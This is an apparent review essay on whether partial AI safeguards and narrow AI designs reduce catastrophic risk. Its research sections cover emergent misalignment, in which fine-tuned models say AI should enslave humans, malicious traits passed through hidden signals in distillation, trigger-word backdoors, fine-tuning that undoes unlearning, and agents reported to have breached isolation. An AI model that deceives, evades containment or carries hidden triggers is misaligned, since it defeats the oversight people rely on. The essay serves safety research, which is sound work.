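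Recommended research includes work on repairing software flaws faster, reporting serious incidents and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures are especially useful against misuse of models whose weights are public. By common benchmarks, such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones, and users can remove many of their safeguards. A laboratory that screens DNA orders can refuse a dangerous one whichever model the customer used.

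By this arithmetic, resilience is a useful layer because it doesn't depend on the model's training or the developer's monitoring. For example, a trick that makes a model ignore its instructions doesn't weaken a DNA supplier's checks. Resilience helps less against a loss of control, because the AI system might interfere with the recovery.

The contributors also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If more developers used the imperfect safeguards they already have, they could therefore reduce some of the risk without new science. The contributors think this will take stronger incentives and ways to hold developers accountable.

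## The case that partial safety is too little or does harm

Some critics think partial safeguards remove too little of the danger to matter. Others think they increase it, because AI grows more powerful before it fails or because people who feel protected use it more.

### A small risk, repeated

Yampolskiy thinks making AI safer is not enough when a single failure could be irreversible. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) wrote that for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". On the podcast The Great Simplification, he compared controlling superintelligence to building a perpetual-motion machine, because developers would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a serious mistake, no matter how much it improves itself or who attacks it.

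Even a low risk adds up if it recurs. If the chance of a catastrophe is r in each year that begins without one having happened, the chance of a catastrophe within N years is

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

A 1% yearly risk of catastrophe becomes a risk of about 39% over 50 years and 87% over 200. A safeguard that halves the yearly risk lowers these figures to about 22% and 63%. It doubles the average wait for a catastrophe from 100 years to 200, but if nothing else changes, the catastrophe still comes eventually.

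Much lower risks accumulate in the same way. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online essay, notes that the Stern Review on climate change assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns against confusing the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over many. People can often reduce the risk in their own century but have much less control over the risk in later ones. A claim that a safeguard halves "the risk" therefore means little unless it specifies the period.

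The best reply to Yampolskiy is that the yearly risk need not stay the same. Suppose researchers need 20 years to find a method of control that makes the risk negligible. At 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe before then is about 18%. A safeguard that halves the yearly risk to 0.5% lowers that chance to just under 10%, so it prevents nearly half of the catastrophes that would otherwise have happened, instead of postponing them.

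If the yearly risks of catastrophe are small and add up to X over the whole future, the chance that no catastrophe ever happens is about e⁻ˣ. If the yearly risk stays constant, X is infinite and that chance is zero. If the risk falls fast enough, X is finite, and any reduction in the early years permanently raises that chance.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that risk may rise for a while and then decline, because richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. But it also finds that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk, partly because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Extra time is therefore useful only if people use it to reduce the danger.

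A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of this work, quotes the researcher Carl Shulman objecting to the model's assumption that the world chooses its level of risk collectively. He says that by the same reasoning, nobody would have built nuclear arsenals. Companies and countries in a race may spend much less on safety than a single planner would.

Yampolskiy accepts part of the reply. He told The Great Simplification that current safeguards provide more time, but warned that a system may now be dangerous even while developers are testing it. He ends his 2022 paper by writing that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, "which is a lot better than doing nothing". He therefore objects to building superintelligence with partial safeguards, not to the safeguards themselves. If he is right that control is impossible, the yearly risk from superintelligence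 will never become negligible, and the extra time is valuable only if people use it to agree on a ban.

### When success is a long way off

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, the institute that Karnofsky criticised in 2012, doubts that modest improvements help a project that is nowhere near safe. He argues this in a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). Amber has invested in a company whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries. The head of the project isn't worried that thieves might trick the drones into giving away money. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him, hoping to raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%.

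Coral answers that good advice multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against a project are a million to one, a fivefold improvement makes them 200,000 to one, and the project is still hopeless. The same improvement helps a project much more if it starts with better odds.

| Chance of success before | Chance after a fivefold improvement in the odds | Share of the failure risk removed |
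|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 200,000 | 0.0004% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| 15% | 47% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 83% | 67% |
| 95% | 99% | 79% |

The last column is the fraction f in the expected-value argument for partial safeguards. On Yudkowsky's curve, f depends on how safe the project already is. A supporter who assumes that an ordinary safeguard will remove a quarter of the risk is also assuming that the project is already fairly close to success.

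Coral expects a curve like this because security depends on everything an attacker can reach and everything those parts interact with. If a system has 20 independent weaknesses, each with a 50% chance of being fatal, its chance of success is 0.5²⁰, or about 1 in a million. Repairing two of them completely raises this only to about 1 in 260,000. Repairing 18 raises it to 25%, and one more repair raises it to 50%.

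This example also suggests a reply, because the first two repairs seem almost worthless but the last one wouldn't help much without them. Early safety work may therefore be worthwhile if people are likely to finish the job, but it has little value if the project will launch with most of its weaknesses unfixed, which is what Coral expects of the drone company.

The argument also depends on where AI developers stand on the curve, which nobody has measured. The million-to-one odds are only an illustration, and Coral says a project with a 15% chance of success would be worth trying to improve. If there is a 10% chance that the starting point is 15%, and success is otherwise hopeless, a fivefold improvement in the odds adds about 3.2 percentage points to the overall chance of success. With a possible loss of $10 trillion, that increase is worth about $320 billion.

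Coral warns against assuming that a problem is easy just because there is no hope otherwise. The calculation doesn't make that mistake, since it puts 90% of the weight on the hopeless case. But the 10% also needs justification, and someone who wants to keep working on a project may set it too high.

### A fall from higher up

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that safety measures may make the eventual disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because it would help her climb higher before she falls, and she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

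Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. **Certain Failure:** a safety failure will occur. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting Worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison:** we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
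4. **Common Decency:** we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Suppose an AI system's power grows by one unit a year and it has a 10% chance of failing each year. On average, it has 10 units of power when it first fails. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance to 5% raises the average to 20. If damage grows with the square of power, the expected damage from the first failure roughly quadruples.

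Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne exempt door locks, sterilised surgical instruments and aircraft maintenance checklists from the argument, because these don't obviously make anything more dangerous later. They also consider three ways to resist the conclusion, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism.

Optimists reject Certain Failure because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. The philosophers answer that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, while a powerful system can do enormous damage by acting at random. AI could help with safety, but if its powers to protect and to harm grow together, it could be disastrous for the power to harm to get ahead even briefly.

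These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but the argument depends on failure being certain. If safeguards cut the chance of ever having a failure from 100% to 40% and doubled the damage a failure would do, the expected damage would still fall by a fifth.

Mitigation means limiting the damage a failure does, so that a failure at greater power need not be worse. The philosophers don't object to ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs, provided they don't encourage faster development. But they think damage is usually harder to undo than to cause, and that mitigation may also affect when failures happen. The timing matters if damage grows with the square of power. A failure sure to happen at 10 units of power then does 100 units of damage, while an equal chance of failure at 5 or 15 units does 125 on average, because a failure at 15 does 225.

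Holists object to judging a safeguard only by the first failure. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you should obviously save the village anyway. The philosophers agree, but note that later AI disasters are not certain like the attacks in the example, because a small early disaster might provoke people to prevent a larger one.

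Other holists say that AI's benefits may outweigh the eventual disaster, or that a more serious first failure will teach people more. The philosophers consider the first claim too speculative. They reply to the second that the same problem arises each time people resume developing AI. They admit they have no decisive answer if the first failure is bad enough to end AI development for good.

People may not need a disaster to learn from, though. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was far below the threshold of 10,000 deaths. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that he was annoyed it hadn't stopped people from building more capable systems, but he also saw some encouraging signs. By his account, the American government had banned a few models, and perhaps 1,200 workers at leading laboratories had asked it for ways to slow development. He didn't show that the attack caused either response.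 Still, safeguards that expose near misses could help people stop the development of more capable systems early. The argument against partial safety is more convincing when safeguards suppress minor failures without revealing their causes.

A defender of limited systems can reject the Comparison premise. If the system in the earlier example is permanently limited to 5 units of power, it can't fail at 10 or 20. Once the system reaches that limit, a safeguard that halves the failure rate makes failures rarer without making any of them worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne themselves mention a ban on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument.

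People who want to use limited systems to build stronger ones can't give this reply. In Omohundro's plan, each safe system helps build a more powerful successor, much as chalk helps the climber go higher. Supporters of such plans have to reject Certain Failure instead, by arguing that the series of increasingly powerful systems can end safely.

### When safeguards encourage more use

People sometimes take more risks when they feel protected, which economists call risk compensation. Suppose an AI agent has a two-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster each time somebody uses it, and people use it 100 million times a year. The chance of a disaster within a year is about 18%. If a new safeguard halves the risk per use but reassured customers use the agent three times as often, the yearly chance rises to about 26%.

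A safeguard that removes a fraction f of the risk per use lowers the total risk only if use grows by a factor of less than 1 / (1 − f). That limit is a doubling of use for a safeguard that removes half the risk, and a tenfold increase for one that removes 90%. The extra use also has benefits, so a higher total risk can be worth accepting. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne suggest that aircraft checklists may have contributed to larger aeroplanes and deadlier crashes, but few people would give up mass air travel for that reason. A higher total risk is much harder to justify when the harm is human extinction.

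False assurance can also affect when companies release a system. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and are therefore unlikely to allow a system's release until it is solved. They may release a system with an illegible problem because they don't recognize the danger. For example, they can easily understand the problem with a chatbot that insults customers, but may not recognize that it also gives subtly bad advice about moral questions. Stopping the insults could bring the release forward and leave less time to discover the bad advice. Dai concludes that making obscure problems easier to understand is more valuable than solving obvious ones.

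One reply, which Dai attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that work on obvious problems may be a necessary step toward solving obscure ones. Researchers who learn to align today's models may gain skills they need to align stronger ones. Dai answers that there may be even more obscure problems that would be safer to work on.

A commenter on Dai's post is suspicious of any argument that opposes a clear improvement because other people will respond badly to it, and would rather address the bad response. In the AI agent example, a regulator could approve a total level of risk, so that a company would need permission before tripling use.

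Dai's argument also assumes that known problems delay release. If competition leads companies to release their systems anyway, solving those problems won't speed up release much. Yampolskiy complains on The Great Simplification that developers release models even after testers have caught them lying, cheating and trying to escape. He exaggerates when he says that models fail every test, but to the extent that his complaint is accurate, it weakens Dai's objection.

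Safety work can also make people more cautious. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), an earlier paper by Yampolskiy, suggests that as more researchers study the dangers, people may put less effort into building AGI, as happened at least temporarily with human cloning and with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is a small example, since it came after the company's own monitoring detected a breach.

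Road safety offers better evidence than these AI examples, but that evidence is mixed. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car-safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because protected drivers took more risks and endangered pedestrians. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts did save lives, though fewer than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that they made people drive more carelessly. Risk compensation is possible, then, but not inevitable. It could be stronger in AI, because reckless drivers may die in their own crashes, while most of the harm from a reckless release may fall on people outside the company.

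### What changes when the system is narrow

The objection that partial safety is too little is much weaker against most narrow systems, because people can recover from failures such as a bad move in Go or a badly planned flight. Yampolskiy gives a different reason in his 2022 paper. He thinks people can make narrow AI safe because it has a finite number of choices, and notes that they can fully verify a simple noughts-and-crosses program. But being able to recover matters more, because a finite number of choices can still be far too many to check, as in Go.

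Yampolskiy makes a similar point about people on the podcast The Great Simplification. No one has ever made a human perfectly safe, and employees sometimes steal data. Society copes because people have roughly equal power, so a group can control one person. A narrow system with few ways to act is usually at least as easy to control as a person. Systems that can design pathogens are again the exception, because even a small yearly chance of misuse adds up over time, as it would for a general AI.

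Yudkowsky's argument favours narrow designs over safeguards added to general ones. Coral says that people who want a secure system must restrict what it does. OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers can't review that much code carefully enough. In the example with 20 weaknesses, leaving out the features responsible for 18 of them raises the chance of success from one in a million to 25%, even if nothing is repaired.

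False assurance is as much a problem for narrow systems as for general ones, and the word "narrow" may itself reassure people. Suppose a company sells a drug-design model and adds a filter that halves the chance that any one customer will use it to make a toxin. If regulators then relax the licensing rules and the number of customers triples, the expected number of toxins rises by half, even though the model still only designs molecules.

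## Whether a strong system can be made narrow and kept narrow

The case for limited systems depends on developers being able to make a system strong in one field and weak elsewhere, and keep it that way. AlphaFold shows that this is possible in at least one field. In most other fields, the strongest systems are general, and developers usually make a specialist by training a general model further on one subject. Experiments on other methods have mostly used small models or artificial tasks, but they show that some kinds of narrowness are much easier to undo than others.

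### Training only on narrow data

The most direct method is to train a new model on only one subject. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested whether a network can learn a difficult skill this way. They invented a task in which each input is a row of 0s and 1s. The first few digits are switches, and each switch turns on a fixed group of the digits that follow. The network has to determine whether the active groups contain an odd or even number of 1s in total.

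Suppose a network is given two switches and six digits, 1 0 1 1 0 0, and has to output whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Switch A selects the first three digits and switch B selects the last three. If only A is on, the relevant digits are 1 0 1, which contain two 1s, so the answer is "even". If only B is on, they are 1 0 0, and the answer is "odd". If both are on, all six digits count, and they contain three 1s, so the answer is "odd". A network that can already do A and B separately can easily do this composite task by combining its two answers, because an even number plus an odd number is always odd.

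The main experiment used four groups of four digits scattered among 64, and the networks had to discover which digits belonged to which group. Within two billion examples, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task when the training data also included the four simple tasks, but none of the 40 did when the data contained only the composite task.

The composite task is hard to learn directly because a network that tracks 15 of the 16 relevant digits is still right only half the time, the same as guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Networks don't try the possibilities one by one, but the counts give a sense of how much easier each simple task is. Once a network has the four simple answers, a later layer can combine them. This isn't the whole explanation, because 19 of 40 networks with only one hidden layer also learned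 the composite task from the mixed data, though much more slowly.

The experiment shows that broad training can be necessary, but not how often it is. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The extra data were also somewhat narrow, since they consisted of simpler versions of the same task. By analogy, a model that designs drugs might need arithmetic and general chemistry but no history or politics. If developers knew what the prerequisites were, they could include them and still get a fairly narrow system.

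Even a language model can be narrow from the start. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes Mini-Enedina, a model with 37.5 million weights trained only on calculations of how beams bend under a load. It almost always predicts the next piece of a calculation correctly, and all its outputs have the right structure. It can't discuss poetry or politics. This is good evidence that narrow training can produce a narrow model, but weaker evidence that the model is strong, because validated engineering software generated the training data, so a conventional program could already do the calculations.

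AlphaFold and GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model that outperformed traditional systems, are better examples of strong but narrow AI. Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting both have large collections of reliable measurements for a model to learn from. Many other kinds of work, such as legal advice or management, have no equivalent data, and much of what a beginner needs to know about them is ordinary knowledge of people and the world.

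### Cutting a general model down

If narrow data aren't enough, developers can train a general model first and then try to extract one skill. Drexler's proposed specialists would come from this kind of process. Michaud and colleagues compared several ways to do it.

Pruning removes parts of a network, such as individual neurons. To decide which ones to remove, researchers can measure how much each neuron matters to the chosen task:

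s = | L(without the neuron) − L(with the neuron) |,

where L is the network's average error on that task. They remove the neurons with the lowest scores, then usually train the network a little more to repair the damage. Distillation instead trains a separate, smaller network, the student, to match the probabilities that the large one, the teacher, gives to each possible answer.

A group-lasso penalty prepares a network for pruning. During further training on the chosen task, the network has to minimize

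L + λ × (‖g₁‖ + ‖g₂‖ + …),

where ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of one neuron's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5λ. The penalty pulls just as hard on a neuron with small weights as on one with large weights, so a neuron that does little for the task tends to lose all its weights together. Researchers can then delete it at almost no cost.

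Michaud and colleagues found that pruning alone often failed to separate two composite tasks that a small network had learned. They removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one task recoverable, but a little retraining could often recover some of the other task too. The amount recovered varied between networks that had learned the same tasks. After training with the group-lasso penalty, they could remove more neurons and could no longer recover the unwanted task.

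Michaud and colleagues then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion weights, into a specialist in Python code. In some versions they removed up to 80% of the neurons in the parts they pruned. Pruning made the model much worse at predicting Python code, but a small amount of further training on Python restored its performance. For the same model size and amount of data, pruning worked much better than training a new model or distilling one from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. They call this result tentative, partly because they didn't adjust the training settings for each model size.

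Removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing the lowest-scoring ones, once the model had received a moderate amount of further training. This suggests that the model has no separate set of Python neurons for developers to keep, or at least none that this scoring method can find. It also means the pruning itself probably did little to select Python over other subjects, since random removal does not target chemistry before code.

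The further training might have removed the pruned language models' other skills, since it used only Python, but Michaud and colleagues didn't test the models on anything else. The models are smaller, but they may not be narrow. A useful test would be to retrain them briefly on another subject and measure how quickly their skill in it returned.

The best method for making a specialist model small may not make it safe. With Llama, plain pruning followed by retraining took less effort than the group-lasso penalty. In the parity networks, however, plain pruning often left the unwanted skill recoverable, and only the penalty reliably removed it. A company that cares mainly about cost would choose plain pruning.

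Distillation has a different weakness, because a student model can learn traits from its teacher that nobody can see in the training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) started with a version of GPT-4.1 that sometimes gave malicious answers. They had it write sequences of numbers, removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and trained an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. The student then gave malicious answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate for students of well-behaved teachers. Training on the teacher's reasoning about school mathematics had a similar effect, even after the researchers removed wrong answers and any sign of malice.

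The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same origin. Cloud and colleagues prove that if both start with the same weights, and the teacher's training moves them by a small step Δₜ, then a student that takes a small step Δₛ toward imitating the teacher will satisfy

Δₛ · Δₜ ≥ 0.

The student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever data it learns from. In the experiments, traits rarely passed between models with different origins. Developers who distil a specialist can therefore reduce the risk of passing on unwanted traits by starting with a student unrelated to the teacher. Developers who prune a model don't have this option, because pruning only removes parts of the original.

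### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can keep knowledge of a dangerous subject out of a broad model by filtering its training data, or remove that knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. For some of the models, they first filtered out documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons.

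The filtering software searched every document for technical terms. The strictest filter discarded any document containing several of these terms, which removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. A gentler version used a small language model to recheck flagged documents in the last stage of training, to keep harmless biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

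For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied a method called circuit breaking to models that had seen all the data. Circuit breaking trains small additions to a finished model that scramble its internal activity only when it processes the dangerous subject. All the models answered questions on harmless biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Circuit breaking and filtering did about equally well. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more on ordinary multiple-choice questions, while filtering lowered them more when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Neither did much damage to the models' other abilities.

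The difference appeared when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model.

| | Filtering before training | Unlearning and similar methods after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the missing subject | Still substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Usually fails within several hundred steps, sometimes within a few dozen |
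| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | No effect | Circuit breaking quickly stops working |
| Supplying the information with the question | Model uses it | Circuit breaking largely prevents this |
| Fine-tuning and supplying the information | Fails | Fails |

The result for unrelated text may matter most in practice, because a company that adapts a published model to its own documents could accidentally remove the safeguard. This probably happens because training after the fact mostly hides knowledge that the model still has, whereas a model trained on filtered data never acquired it.

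Ten thousand steps is a lot by this field's standards, but not for a determined attacker, since someone who can run a hundred steps can easily run thousands. The attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the original training data. The researchers think good data may be harder to get than computing power. Their documents and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably require more expertise.

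Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When the researchers included a summary of a relevant scientific paper with each question, the filtered models did well. A model that can search the internet may therefore recover much of what the filter removed, although its user could often have found the same information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model private could take advantage of this by giving trusted biologists a database that other users can't reach.

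Filtering training data works better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any special knowledge. If so, a developer can use filtering to keep a model from learning virology, but not to keep it from being dishonest.

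These models were far less capable than current ones, and they were tested on multiple-choice questions, not on practical help with an experiment. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data, as Drexler feared. In mid-2026, careful selection of training data was still the safeguard that users found hardest to remove from a published model, and researchers were still trying to develop unlearning that reliably survives retraining.

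### When a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning a general model on one task is the usual way to make a specialist, but it can change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each was answered with code that had a security flaw, without explanation. As intended, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

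The researchers also asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were harmful or malicious, and some included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. Dung and Mai include this effect, called emergent misalignment, in their list of ways safety techniques can fail.

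The eight questions gave unusually high rates. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the original experiments found only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Even 6% is a lot for a model trained only on code.

In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the intention the examples imply as well as to their content. Models that had learned to comply with harmful requests didn't show the same broad misalignment. The models fine-tuned on unrequested insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a test that looked only for refusals could miss the problem.

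The controls also suggest that a company that fine-tunes a model on sound code or accurate medical advice has little reason to expect a malicious one. A few mistakes in the data may not matter much either. Betley and colleagues cite work in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. The danger is greater if most of the data are bad in a way that nobody has noticed, or if somebody has tampered with them. Fine-tuning can also produce a model that misbehaves only when a particular word appears in the request, and ordinary tests would probably not include that word.

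#### How common it is

Later studies disagree about how easily the effect occurs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in very large ones. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of data and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. Their score for each kind is

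(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceived people 10% of the time before fine-tuning and 55% of the time afterwards, it would score 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model always misbehaves.

The average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and the two newest models scored lowest. This is encouraging, but the fine-tuning method adjusted only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, so it may have had less influence on that model. Ministral lost some general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may have been incompetence. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between score and model size, though their largest model had 70 billion weights, well below the 200 billion at which *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent effects.

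Small details of the data can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again. Fixing a specialist model with a little extra training may therefore not be permanent.

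#### Why it happens

One explanation is that a language model already contains something like a reckless character, which bad examples activate. Nadaf looked for it in a model with 14 billion weights before any fine-tuning. He had the model process the same reply twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. This pattern of differences was similar in four unrelated fields. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding it to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

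Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, arguing that the bad behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, as any learned behaviour might. Before fine-tuning, they used the model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers, with an average correlation between distance and maliciousness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They reported results from the layer of each network where this relationship was strongest and averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, so predictions about a single prompt would probably be less accurate.

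Their best evidence against a single hidden character comes from changing the form of the data. When they rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. Training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice produced very similar internal changes, but the changes from bad medical advice and insecure code had almost nothing in common. Removing the pattern associated with insecure code even made a model trained on bad medical advice worse.

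The results of a later experiment are consistent with both a common mechanism and Li and colleagues' account. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a small model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Three of the five most important attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words, were the same in all three cases. Restoring the five heads to their original state cut misaligned answers from 51% to 13% for the financial model and from 39% to 23% for the medical one. However, all three datasets consisted of advice, so Li and colleagues would also expect similar changes. The test used only nine prompts.

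The cause therefore remains unsettled, and the two explanations call for different precautions. If a general character is responsible, developers could monitor for it in every specialist. If similarity to the training data is responsible, they should concentrate their tests on requests that resemble those data, because a specialist that passed a few general questions could still be dangerous near its own field.

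#### Keeping the lesson narrow

Neither account yet gives developers a reliable way to teach a model a narrow bad behaviour without causing broader misalignment. Nadaf's intervention prevented the broader misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule, looking for a version that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere, but found no strong example.

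Stopping training early may be a workable compromise. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually master the task before they become misaligned, and that stopping at the right moment avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping more than 90% of the performance. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, after closely tracking one model's training. The newer result covers more models, but it requires developers to test for misalignment during training and to know which questions to ask. The result is also compatible with Zhang and colleagues' findings, because a model whose training stops early hasn't learned its task quite as thoroughly.

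A specialist made this way is still a general model. Good fine-tuning data may keep it well behaved, but its other abilities remain, and a user may be able to bring them out. Mini-Enedina, by contrast, was trained only on material about beams, so a user could not prompt it to argue for enslaving humanity.

### What each method limits, and how durably

Limiting a model's access leaves its abilities intact, so keeping it narrow depends on the barriers holding. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had breached their barriers in the attack on Hugging Face that July.

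| Method | What it limits | How durable the limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Training only on narrow data | Nearly everything outside the data | Probably high, because there is little hidden skill to recover, but few researchers have tried to broaden such models |
| Pruning | Size, and sometimes other skills | Unknown for language models; in small networks, unwanted skills often returned unless a group-lasso penalty came first |
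| Distillation into a new model | Size, and perhaps skills absent from the lessons | Unknown; hidden traits can pass to a student with the same origin as its teacher |
| Filtering training data | Knowledge of a chosen subject | Withstands thousands of steps of retraining, but not information supplied by a user |
| Unlearning after training | Use of knowledge the model may still have | Low; a few hundred steps of retraining usually reverse it |
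| Fine-tuning on one task | Usual behaviour on that task, not the range of abilities | Low; further training can change it again, and effects may spread to other tasks |
| Restricting access and permissions | Ways of affecting the outside world | Lasts only while the barriers hold and somebody enforces them |

The right method for a capability-limited safety case depends on who will hold the weights. If the developer keeps them, it can repair a limit when a test reveals a weakness. If it publishes them, it has to show that the limits within the model survive retraining by people with more time and money than its own testers. So far, researchers have shown substantial resistance to retraining only in fairly small models, and only where the limit consisted of missing knowledge. Nobody has shown it for a strong general model that was later narrowed to a single field.

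## Whether limited systems can compete with general ones

A limited system reduces risk only if people use it in place of a more general or more autonomous one. Karnofsky's critics doubted that people would. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen developed this doubt into a detailed argument that agents will outcompete tools because they are worth more to users and learn better.

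### The cost of a person in the loop

The economic half of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can never make the process more than

1 / h

times as fast. In Gwern's example, a person who causes half the delay in a trading program's decisions limits it to twice its present speed, however good the software becomes.

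Human checking takes up a larger share of the total time as AI improves. Suppose an AI system takes nine hours to write a report and a person takes one hour to check it. Dropping the check saves a tenth of the time. If a later system writes the report in six minutes, dropping the check makes the process 11 times as fast.

Human checks on an AI system may also become less useful as the system improves. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced mouse click. People who rely on a system can also lose the skill they would need to correct it.

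Users mostly want results. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach a destination, and would usually be happy not to drive. Gwern expects people to choose agents unless they are considerably worse than tools. He acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the shift to agents in some fields.

Developers have behaved much as he predicted. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Bengio said in January 2025 that companies were investing heavily in agents because of the "irresistible" pressure to automate work and cut costs. A year later he said that agents' abilities had grown exponentially. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that laboratories build agents because users want them and because doing so makes business sense.

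This is evidence for autonomy more than for generality, since an agent can be narrow. One of Gwern's examples is YouTube, which replaced a program that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, but the new program still only recommended videos.

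To support the case for general systems, Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a modern economy contains too many different tasks for anyone to write special-purpose software for them all, and that some of the tasks would change before the programmers finished.

### Whether agents learn better

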